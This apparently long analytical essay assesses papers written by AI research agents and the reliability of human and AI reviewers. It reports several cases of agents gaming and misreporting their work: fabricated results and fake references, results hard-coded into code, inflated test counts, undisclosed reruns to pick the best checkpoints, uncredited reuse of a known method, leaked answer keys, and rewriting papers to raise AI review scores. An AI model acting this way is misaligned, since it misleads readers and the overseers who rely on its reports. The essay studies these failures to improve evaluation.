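Advocates of greater autonomy think that much of this supervision will soon be unnecessary. Lu and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every seven months, and they expect many coding and debugging problems to disappear soon. In their tests, newer models also produced papers that their automated reviewer rated higher. If this progress continues, requiring people to approve every step because of current errors may needlessly slow down future systems. Lu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some weaknesses, such as confidently stated errors, could persist.

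Intology emphasizes Zochi's speed and breadth. The system usually needs hours to validate a method and days to complete a paper, so it could explore far more questions than people have time to supervise. The company also argues that readers should judge a contribution by its substance rather than its source. DiscoveryAgent's results offer some support for autonomy where success is easy to measure. Without steering, the agent built a classifier of variable stars with 86.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.6% for models that used expert-designed features. On the protein task, the steered run did only slightly better than the autonomous one.

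Fujimura argues that if people choose the questions and show only the best papers, nobody finds out which questions an agent would have chosen or how often it fails. Letting the agent choose the question and reporting every run makes the human role small, explicit and testable. This is a good reason to run such experiments, even for researchers who would never let an agent choose the questions in their own laboratories.

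The developers are more cautious about autonomy in everyday research. Intology planned to offer Zochi primarily as a copilot. Abdelmoneum and colleagues write that their project is not about full automation or about having AI come up with the research idea, though they add "Yet." as a footnote to both statements.

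## What review scores say about papers written by agents

Most of the evidence about the quality of agents' papers comes from review scores, because few people have time to check the papers in detail. The reviewer may be a person or another AI system. A manuscript-only review covers the text and figures, while an artifact-aware review also covers the code, logs and result files. The same papers can score respectably in one kind of review and poorly in the other.

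### The workshop trial

The best-known scores come from human reviewers at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on failed ideas in deep learning. After some manual filtering, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist. The reviewers read 43 papers in total and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, or two weak accepts and an accept. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted. Lu and colleagues reviewed all three themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

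The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so its threshold was low. Three papers are also too few for a comparison with human authors. If each paper had the average 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted 22% of the time, so a single acceptance is only weak evidence that the papers were worse than average. But they could also have been much worse, since with a 10% chance each, at least one would still be accepted 27% of the time.

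### Counting the submissions

That chance rises quickly with the number of submissions. If each of $n$ papers has an independent chance $p$ of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is

$$
1-(1-p)^n.
$$

If each paper has a $p = 0.1$ chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With thirty papers, it is about 96%. A company could submit ten such papers, announce only the one that got in, and truthfully say that its system had passed peer review, although nine in ten of the system's papers would fail. Sending one paper to several venues in turn has a similar effect, because reviewers often disagree. Lu and colleagues used only one venue and reported all three outcomes, which makes their result much easier to interpret than an announcement of a single acceptance.

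Agents4Science is a venue for papers with AI agents as primary authors. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that three language models scored its 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The experts accepted 48 papers, which is 61% of those they read but only 19% of the submissions. They never saw the other 174, so it is unclear how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

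### The Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, which can score far more papers than people could read. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the text of a paper with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and writes five separate reviews. The same model then acts as area chair, combining the reviews into a meta-review with a decision to accept or reject. The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature or look at code and logs.

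The team compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. The model might have seen older decisions in training, so they separately tested papers from 2025, after its training cutoff. For a human baseline, they used an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which about 10% of submissions went to two independent committees. They treated one committee's decision as correct and measured how often the other committee's decision matched it.

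| Reviewer | Approved, of the accepted papers | Approved, of the rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Other human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer approves and the share of rejected papers that it turns down. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer matches the human committee at 66%, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as people. But the human committee missed about half of the good papers and approved few bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer approved most of the good papers and about half of the bad ones. For papers by agents, approving bad ones is the more serious error, because an agent can produce almost any number of them.

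The Automated Reviewer also has a higher F1 than the human committee, 0.67 against 0.49. However, F1 tends to rise with the share of accepted papers in the test, which was 44% for the 2025 ICLR papers given to the Automated Reviewer and 27% for the NeurIPS papers given to the committee. At 27%, the Automated Reviewer's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.51.

The automated reviewer's strictness depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. In one test, Lu and colleagues told it to reject papers when uncertain. It then approved 18% of the rejected papers, down from 45%, but it also rejected 41% of the accepted papers, up from 15%. With its standard instructions, it scored all three workshop papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team adapted the instructions to a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had also favored. This is encouraging, but picking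 one of the three papers at random would give the same match a third of the time.

### Scores fitted to human reviews

*Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, by Jiang and Ng, describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an online tool that many later tests use. It extracts a paper's text, searches for related work and writes a review. A language model rates the paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments, and a formula combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. Jiang and Ng fitted the formula to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested it on another 147.

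The tool's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's, about the same as the 0.41 between two human reviewers. The tool was worse than a human reviewer at predicting decisions. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 75% of the time when the tool did the scoring and 84% of the time when one human reviewer did. Jiang and Ng point out that this comparison favors the human, whose score had influenced the decision.

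AI reviewers did worse in a larger comparison. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the corresponding figures for 8,015 papers are 71% for averaged AI scores and 82% for averaged human scores. AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores but at 0.49 with each other, so a panel of several AI reviewers provides less independent judgment than its size suggests. AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, against 4.3 for people.

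The same study describes "paper laundering", in which software rewrites a paper to raise its AI review score without improving the science. It costs about $0.25 per paper. An agent that keeps revising its manuscript in response to simulated reviews could do much the same thing, even if nobody intended it.

### ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University, May 2026) compared reviews based on the manuscript alone with reviews of the same papers that also considered their artifacts. The researchers gave three coding agents short guidelines instead of an elaborate scaffold: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent worked three times on each of 13 computer science topics, such as compilers, privacy and computer vision, which produced 117 papers. For each paper, the agent chose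 the idea, ran the experiments, wrote the manuscript and reviewed its own work along the way.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer then scored the manuscripts. For the artifact-aware review, all three agents read every paper and could inspect, but not change, the code, logs and results behind it. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper along with its artifacts and the AI reviews. They focused on integrity because anyone can check a number against a result file, while novelty is partly a matter of opinion.

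For comparison, the Stanford tool also scored 200 human-written ICLR 2025 submissions and 102 papers by FARS, the system that produced 166 papers in its first public run. The tool gives no decision, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and noted whether it recommended acceptance:

| Papers | Number | Manuscript-only score | Manuscript-only reviews recommending acceptance | Artifact-aware score |
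|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% | not tested |
| Human, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% | not tested |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% | not tested |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code looks competitive with people. Its papers score 5.45 on average, just above the 5.42 of a typical human submission (the average for accepted and rejected papers, weighted by ICLR's 32% acceptance rate). It also scored higher than FARS, a far more elaborate system, at a small fraction of the cost.

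But a score near 5.4 means little. The tool's average scores for accepted and rejected human-written papers differed by only 0.25 points, whereas human reviewers' average scores for the same papers differed by 1.52. If the tool's scores are roughly normally distributed, the averages and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report imply that an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time, well below the 75% that Jiang and Ng found. The 0.25-point gap is probably narrow partly because a formula fitted to noisy human scores tends to predict values close to the average.

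The recommendations are also less favorable to Claude Code than the scores are. The tool recommended 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 41% of Claude Code's papers.

### How much an approval is worth

Suppose 1,000 human-written papers go to a conference that accepts 32% of them. The Stanford tool would recommend 76% of the 320 that the conference accepts, or about 243, and 52% of the 680 that it rejects, or about 354. The chance that a recommended paper gets in is therefore

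$$
\frac{0.32\times 0.76}{0.32\times 0.76+0.68\times 0.52}\approx\frac{243}{243+354}\approx 41\%.
$$

An approval raises the chance of acceptance from 32% to only 41%, and the lack of one lowers it to 19%. By the same calculation, the chance of acceptance is 43% after an approval from the Automated Reviewer, using its error rates on 2025 papers, and 57% after one from the second human committee at NeurIPS.

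When an agent's papers are weaker, the tool's approval raises the chance that a paper is good enough by even fewer percentage points. If only 5% of an agent's papers are good enough for the conference, about 7% of the ones the tool approves are. The true figure may be lower, because the tool's error rates come from human-written papers, and an agent that makes up its results could write a manuscript that looks like a good human paper.

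### Fabrication, small experiments and abandoned plans

Average scores were lower when reviewers could see the artifacts, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. One paper by Claude Code averaged 6, and no other paper averaged more than 5.33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

The lower scores can't all be due to the artifacts, because the reviewers and their instructions were different too. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69, so a different panel could easily have produced a smaller or larger drop. A fairer test would have the same three agents review the manuscripts with and without the artifacts. Reviewing human-written papers and their code in the same way would also help.

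The human inspection is better evidence. It found three main problems, and the agents had them to very different degrees:

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: results or settings don't match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabrication: fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
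| Departures from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues use "fabricated" broadly. They count a setting in the text that differs from the configuration file as a mismatch, and a real publication cited with wrong details as a fake reference. Some of these papers may therefore contain careless errors rather than made-up content.

Some results were plainly made up. For one paper on adapting image classifiers, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark results into the program and produced the individual runs by sampling random values around them. The paper also reported analyses that had no code. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per paper on average, but finished its projects fastest, in 4.1 hours. Claude Code planned 10.6 and took 13 hours.

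An underpowered experiment is too small for its purpose, for example because it uses a single small data set or one random seed. Codex planned only 5.7 experiments per paper and often called its work a pilot study. This kept its papers mostly honest, but many of them showed little as a result. A typical example would be a test of the training schedule with one seed on one image data set. An honest report of that test would pass the integrity check but tell readers almost nothing about the bump.

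A departure from the plan means that the agent left out something it had promised, such as a baseline or an ablation. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when they cited newer ones. Codex repeated the eight topics that need graphics processors, this time on much more powerful machines, and its average artifact-aware score fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

Manuscript-only scores were especially misleading for papers about data sets and benchmarks. These papers had the highest average manuscript-only score of the 13 topics, at 5.79, but averaged only 4.22 in the artifact-aware review.

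Reviewers with access to a paper's artifacts don't always use them well. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 programs, but the artifacts supported only 20. The instructions for the artifact-aware review made a mismatch between a paper's numbers and its result files grounds for automatic rejection. The paper still averaged 5.33, so at least one of the three AI reviewers must have given it a 6 or more.

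Specialized audit software has the same difficulty. *Beyond the Text* reports a manual check of 96 code repositories produced by AutoSOTA, the system that improves published methods, which found inconsistencies between report and code in 28. The paper's auditor, ReAgent, flagged 23 of those 28, but its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 16 sound ones. Rerunning the code also missed some inconsistencies. The reported numbers could be reproduced for 33 repositories, but eight of these had code that didn't match the claims.

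### Human reviews of FARS papers

FARS's developers recruited volunteers who could inspect the artifacts. Tang and colleagues selected 88 experienced reviewers, of whom 55 submitted 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers used the ICLR 2026 scale (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10) and had to check the claims against the code, logs and raw output.

The average paper scored 3.23, about a point below the 4.21 average for all submissions to ICLR 2026, even though the review rules somewhat favored the system. Reviewers were told not to penalize short papers or well-tested negative results. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10. Presentation averaged 2.46 out of 4 and contribution 2.00, and the contribution score correlated most strongly with the overall rating. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers.

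Sixteen papers (11%) averaged 6, the acceptance threshold, but 14 of them had a single reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, two averaged 6, and chance could account for both. Those 95 papers received 237 reviews, about 36 of which gave a 6. If those 6s had been spread at random, one or two papers would have received only 6s.

The reviewers chose which papers to read and had some help from a language model on about three quarters of the reviews, mostly with summaries and polishing. The scores are therefore not equivalent to conference scores. They are still the largest set of human judgments on unselected papers by an agent, and they are consistent with ResearchArena's finding that writing quality was a smaller problem than the research.

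### Later tests with newer models

Stronger models have been released since ResearchArena, and some later scores are much higher. *ScientistTwo* reports that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer accepted 72.1% of its system's papers and that another AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, accepted 91.9%. With both reviewers, the papers' average score was higher than that of accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

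These acceptance rates are much higher than those of earlier agents, but they don't establish that human reviewers would accept the papers. The percentages correspond to 62 and 79 of 86 papers, one for each problem on which the system beat the published result, so they exclude its 21 failures. The system also revises its drafts in response to simulated reviews, which probably helps more with AI reviewers than with human ones. The reproducible scores in its code audit are stronger evidence of quality than the acceptance rates.

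Fujimura reported all five papers from the October 2026 runs, not a selection. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did the research in those runs. Two models from other companies, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, reviewed each final paper twice. The reviewers could search the web but did not see the code or data.

| Reviewer | Average score (1–10) | Good enough for a workshop | Good enough for a leading conference |
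|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5.4 | Yes in all 10 reviews | Borderline in 4, no in 6 |
| Muse Wonder | 4.1 | Yes in 3, borderline in 7 | No in all 10 |

The workshop was hypothetical, with an acceptance rate of about 70%, the same as in The AI Scientist's trial. By these judgments, an agent with a newer model can reach roughly that level without anyone selecting its best papers. But the Gemini and Muse scores haven't been calibrated against human decisions, and the choice of reviewer makes a big difference. Two reviews of the same paper by the same model differed by about half a point on average, while the two models' averages were 1.3 points apart. On the ICLR 2026 scale, Gemini's average would match the average for accepted papers, and Muse's would be slightly below the average for all submissions.

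## Whether producing a paper shows the ability to do research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, with each generation of models helping to build the next. An accepted paper by an agent looks like a sign that this has begun. But getting from the paper to the forecast takes three premises:

1. Soundness: accepted papers report sound work.
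2. Typicality: accepted papers are typical of what the system produces.
3. Skills: producing such papers exercises the skills that important research needs.

Many of the known cases don't meet the conditions of soundness and typicality. Many papers in ResearchArena reported results that didn't match their files, and people selected only three of 37 write-ups for the workshop trial. Developers can fix both problems by checking the code and publishing every run. ScientistTwo's scores were reproducible in all the audited papers, and Fujimura reported all five runs. If a system meets both conditions, the forecast depends on the premise about skills.

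Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a project that supports some of the premises better than others. They gave a chain of AI agents four research ideas, which they had chosen from combinations of published papers after asking some of the original researchers for advice. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), which Agents4Science accepted. The paper passed the organizers' code audit, so the work was probably sound. But it was hardly typical, since the other three attempts failed and people had to stop most of the failing experiments themselves. The human reviewer found the paper technically sound but noted that its method came from elsewhere and that its main original contribution was showing the method's limits. It is hard to say how much important research consists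 of work like this.

### What a rising score measures

Lu and colleagues offer the best-known evidence for the premise about skills. They ran The AI Scientist with many language models and compared the Automated Reviewer's scores for the papers with the models' release dates. Papers from newer models scored higher (p < 0.00001), and those from the most recent models came close to borderline acceptance at a workshop. Lu and colleagues infer that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

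The low p-value makes it nearly certain that the scores are rising, but it doesn't tell us what is improving. The Automated Reviewer reads only the manuscript. Suppose, as an invented example, that its score is the average of a mark for writing and a mark for research:

| Model generation | Writing | Research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
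| 4 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Writing reaches the top of the scale in the fourth generation, and from then on the score rises by only 0.25 points per generation. Extrapolating from the first three scores would give 8.5 for the fifth generation, which is too high. The research mark rises throughout, but much more slowly than the first three scores do.

Nobody knows whether there is a similar split behind the real scores. The trend is a good reason to expect better manuscripts from future agents, but a weaker one to expect better research. Lu and colleagues themselves are unsure whether AI systems can produce ideas like the great conceptual leaps of science.

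### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in July 2026 with a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

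The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behavior, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN and similar networks, which predict missing labels in a table without training on that table. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old, for example because a hospital starts to treat different patients. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data merely looked different.

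The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for graphics processors, and access to the web. People stepped in three times: they repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. The authors then graded the papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
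|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. The agents' problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulties.

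The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial changes to the data. With more than a hundred hours left, it wrote a paper instead of trying a new approach. The paper argued that the internal workings of these networks offer no advantage for detecting harmful changes. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed signals can't show that no signal works. The agent also proposed a detector that uses only the network's predictions. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones.

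The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from one method and dropped the other two. Much later, it compared that method with a rival trained on the same budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They chose small or hand-picked data sets and treated weak negative results as findings.
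- They didn't respond creatively when a design turned out to be flawed.
- They repaired individual experiments but never went back and restarted the project.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before a deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

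During revision, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. It never recommended acceptance, but it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other AI reviewers were much harsher.

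The agents did far better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except the fault in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Subordinate agents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

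Forecasters should consider engineering and judgment separately. These results are a reason to expect agents to take over running experiments sooner than many people thought, but also to expect a longer wait before a researcher can hand over an open question and get back a useful answer.

### Inventing a training method

Agents might be at a disadvantage on open questions, which have no score to improve. The research group Epoch AI gave them a score in InnovationEval, the test in which agents reran nearly identical training runs and picked the best results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Their task was to invent a method of post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation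 Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

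Neither write-up was open about the reruns, although Fable 5 had noted during the work that its own were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently than it had on InnovationEval when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with it. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The behavior differed possibly because InnovationEval gave the model a number to beat, and repeated runs are an easy way to raise a number. This is only a guess, since the two tests differed in many other ways. If it is right, a model's honesty on open questions is poor evidence of its honesty on benchmarks.

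Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but did not acknowledge the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. None of the models matched the original result, not even Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

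Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, so the test shows that agents fall short of a good human result, which is harder to match than a typical one. Nobody knows how many human teams spent as much computing time on post-training ideas that failed, and most researchers would probably also fail to match SDPO on demand. Forecasters should still expect an AI system to take longer to find better training methods unaided than they had estimated. They shouldn't count GPT-6 Astra's higher score as progress in invention, because the model already had the answer.

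### How a failed idea becomes a paper

The agents in all these projects could produce a manuscript after their original idea had failed. One of Trehan and Chopra's attempts was meant to combine a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, with a planner that searches through possible actions. The planner's errors were supposed to help train the world model. After 1% of the training steps, the project ran into limits on computing time. The coding agent then proposed replacing the planner with a simpler, well-known method, which it described as more efficient. This would have removed the idea the experiment was meant to test.

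Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, one of six recurring problems in their four attempts. The others are favoring whatever was common in the training data, losing track of earlier decisions in long projects, declaring success despite obvious failure, knowing too little about the field, and having weak taste in designing experiments. To limit the drift, they had the agents write and check the code before running it, as two separate tasks.

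The proposed explanation for the preference for familiar methods could apply to many other systems. Published papers rarely explain why an obvious approach doesn't work, so a model trained on them learns much more about methods that succeeded than about ones that failed. Experienced researchers have usually tried several of those failed methods themselves. If this explanation is right, training on more published text won't fix the problem, but training on records of failed projects might, and research agents now produce many such records.

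An agent can also write up a failed idea as a negative result. The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper, Trehan and Chopra's accepted paper and both papers in the shadow evaluations reported negative results. Such results are fine if the test was strong enough to find an effect. But a human researcher whose first idea fails often has to find a better one, which may be the hardest part of the job, and an agent that can always write up the failure doesn't have to do this. The shadow evaluations may have encouraged agents to write up failures, because they had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing.

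A complete manuscript requires coding, analysis and writing, and agents are now good at much of that. The main weakness in the premise about skills is that an agent can produce a manuscript without having to recover from a bad idea. Evidence that an agent abandoned its first approach and found a better one would therefore be more useful to a forecaster than another accepted negative result.

### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

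A single agent might recover better if others criticized and inspired it. *A Society of AI Scientists*, an experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and many colleagues, tested a large community of agents. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates its release to November 19, 2026.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents in 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, mostly on small open-weight language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a preprint server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

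In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were under little pressure to invent successes. Audits recomputed main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most of these referees read only the text. While reviewing was paused, the journal's AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes, such as a program that looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically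 significant.

A small test shows how little the text-only reviews were worth. The referees objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, which sounds useful. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions were faulty, the chance that a paper with an objection was really faulty would be

$$
\frac{11}{11+10}\approx 52\%.
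$$

A referee's objection alone would be little better than a coin toss for judging whether a paper's main conclusion holds. An AI guest editor got much clearer answers by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and running them on the submitted data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where the criticism was major and in 24 of the 120 where it was minor.

These numbers bear on Kirgis and colleagues' suggestion that if AI reviewers can recognize good research, developers could train agents to satisfy them, and the agents' judgment might improve quickly. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers rejected two bad papers, but they might have rejected good papers too. The journal's results suggest that training against text-only referees would mostly teach agents to write differently. Training against reviewers that run the code looks more promising for catching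 errors, although a program can't check whether a question was worth asking.

Code can't determine what a result means either. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Nguyen had objected to a similar inference in the TabPFN paper. In the schedule project, removing the bump lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.16. A rough 95% interval for the drop is −0.2 to 0.4 points, so the bump could account for most of the 0.6-point gain. The result therefore supports writing "we found no clear effect of the bump" rather than "the bump has no effect."

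### How often the agents introduced something new

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the experiment's outputs as more rigorous than human work but with far fewer novel concepts. The evidence for these two claims differs in strength.

The finding about rigor comes from two Gemini models that compared 202 of the agents' studies with matching human preprints without knowing who wrote them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigor and on how well their claims fitted the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. But the judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations the researchers tested failed a simple check with scrambled words. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory,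 which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

A comparison within one field gives a clearer picture of novelty. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a network new tasks without making it forget old ones, and it was the agents' largest topic. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers from major conferences:

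| | Agents' studies | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, but offered no solution. Maier reports that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark others could use.

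The table overstates the gap, because the human papers had passed peer review and the agents' studies had not. Conferences favor new methods, so rejected human papers would probably look less novel. But selection can explain only part of the gap. If human submissions were just like the agents' studies, 11% of them would beat the strongest baseline. If a conference accepted 27% of submissions and always preferred those papers, they would make up 11/27 = 41% of the accepted papers. The real figure is 76%, and real reviewers are far less consistent.

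The community's rules may also have led to fewer new methods. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, which encourages honesty but gives an agent less reason to keep looking for a solution. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring.

*A Society of Researchers* describes an attempt to find such rules. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) run a community of about ten thousand agents in which research groups compete for computing time. Some agents are "mavericks" who propose risky work, and others are skeptics who try to refute results. A person sets the calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. The first call was only for better ways to train language models.

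The agents settled on growth, a known technique that builds a large model from a smaller trained one. An early study left open whether to count the compute used to train the small model. A separate group then rebuilt the experiment with that compute included and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree. Nobody outside the community has reviewed the papers.

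If the result holds, it would be one of the better examples of agents finding and fixing a weakness in a line of research. The person in charge narrowed the later calls, but did so using questions from the agents' own papers. Such communities may still lack variety, however large they are. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models, or roughly 200, were not duplicates. At that rate, adding agents would mostly add repetition.

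The two communities should make a forecaster more confident that agents can check numbers and code on a large scale. They are also evidence against forecasting total output by multiplying one agent's output by the number of agents, since a company with ten thousand research agents may get much less than ten thousand times as many new ideas as one agent would produce.

### Small samples, unblinded graders and old models

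Two rejected papers are a small sample. Before the shadow evaluations, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the agents would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. If each paper had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time, so the grades alone are only weak evidence against the prediction. Even a system that succeeded on three quarters of such questions would fail both about 6% of the time.

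The logs are more informative than the grades because similar failures appeared in all five runs, including two early trials and the repetition with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex. The Codex agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the Claude agent by finding data with a real change rather than an artificial one. But all three TabPFN runs addressed the same question, so they are weak evidence of how agents do on other questions.

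The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core research team, co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. Several members of the team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose this as a possible bias.

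I doubt that unblinded grading explains grades as low as 1 and 2, because AI reviewers found many of the same faults from the PDF alone.

 A fairer design would give the graders a human-written answer to the same question as well, without saying which was which.

The objection about old models is more serious. AI companies have released stronger models since the summer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye likewise call progress exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Extended reasoning also helped in the shadow evaluations. In early trials without it, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the researchers never sent them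 to the graders.

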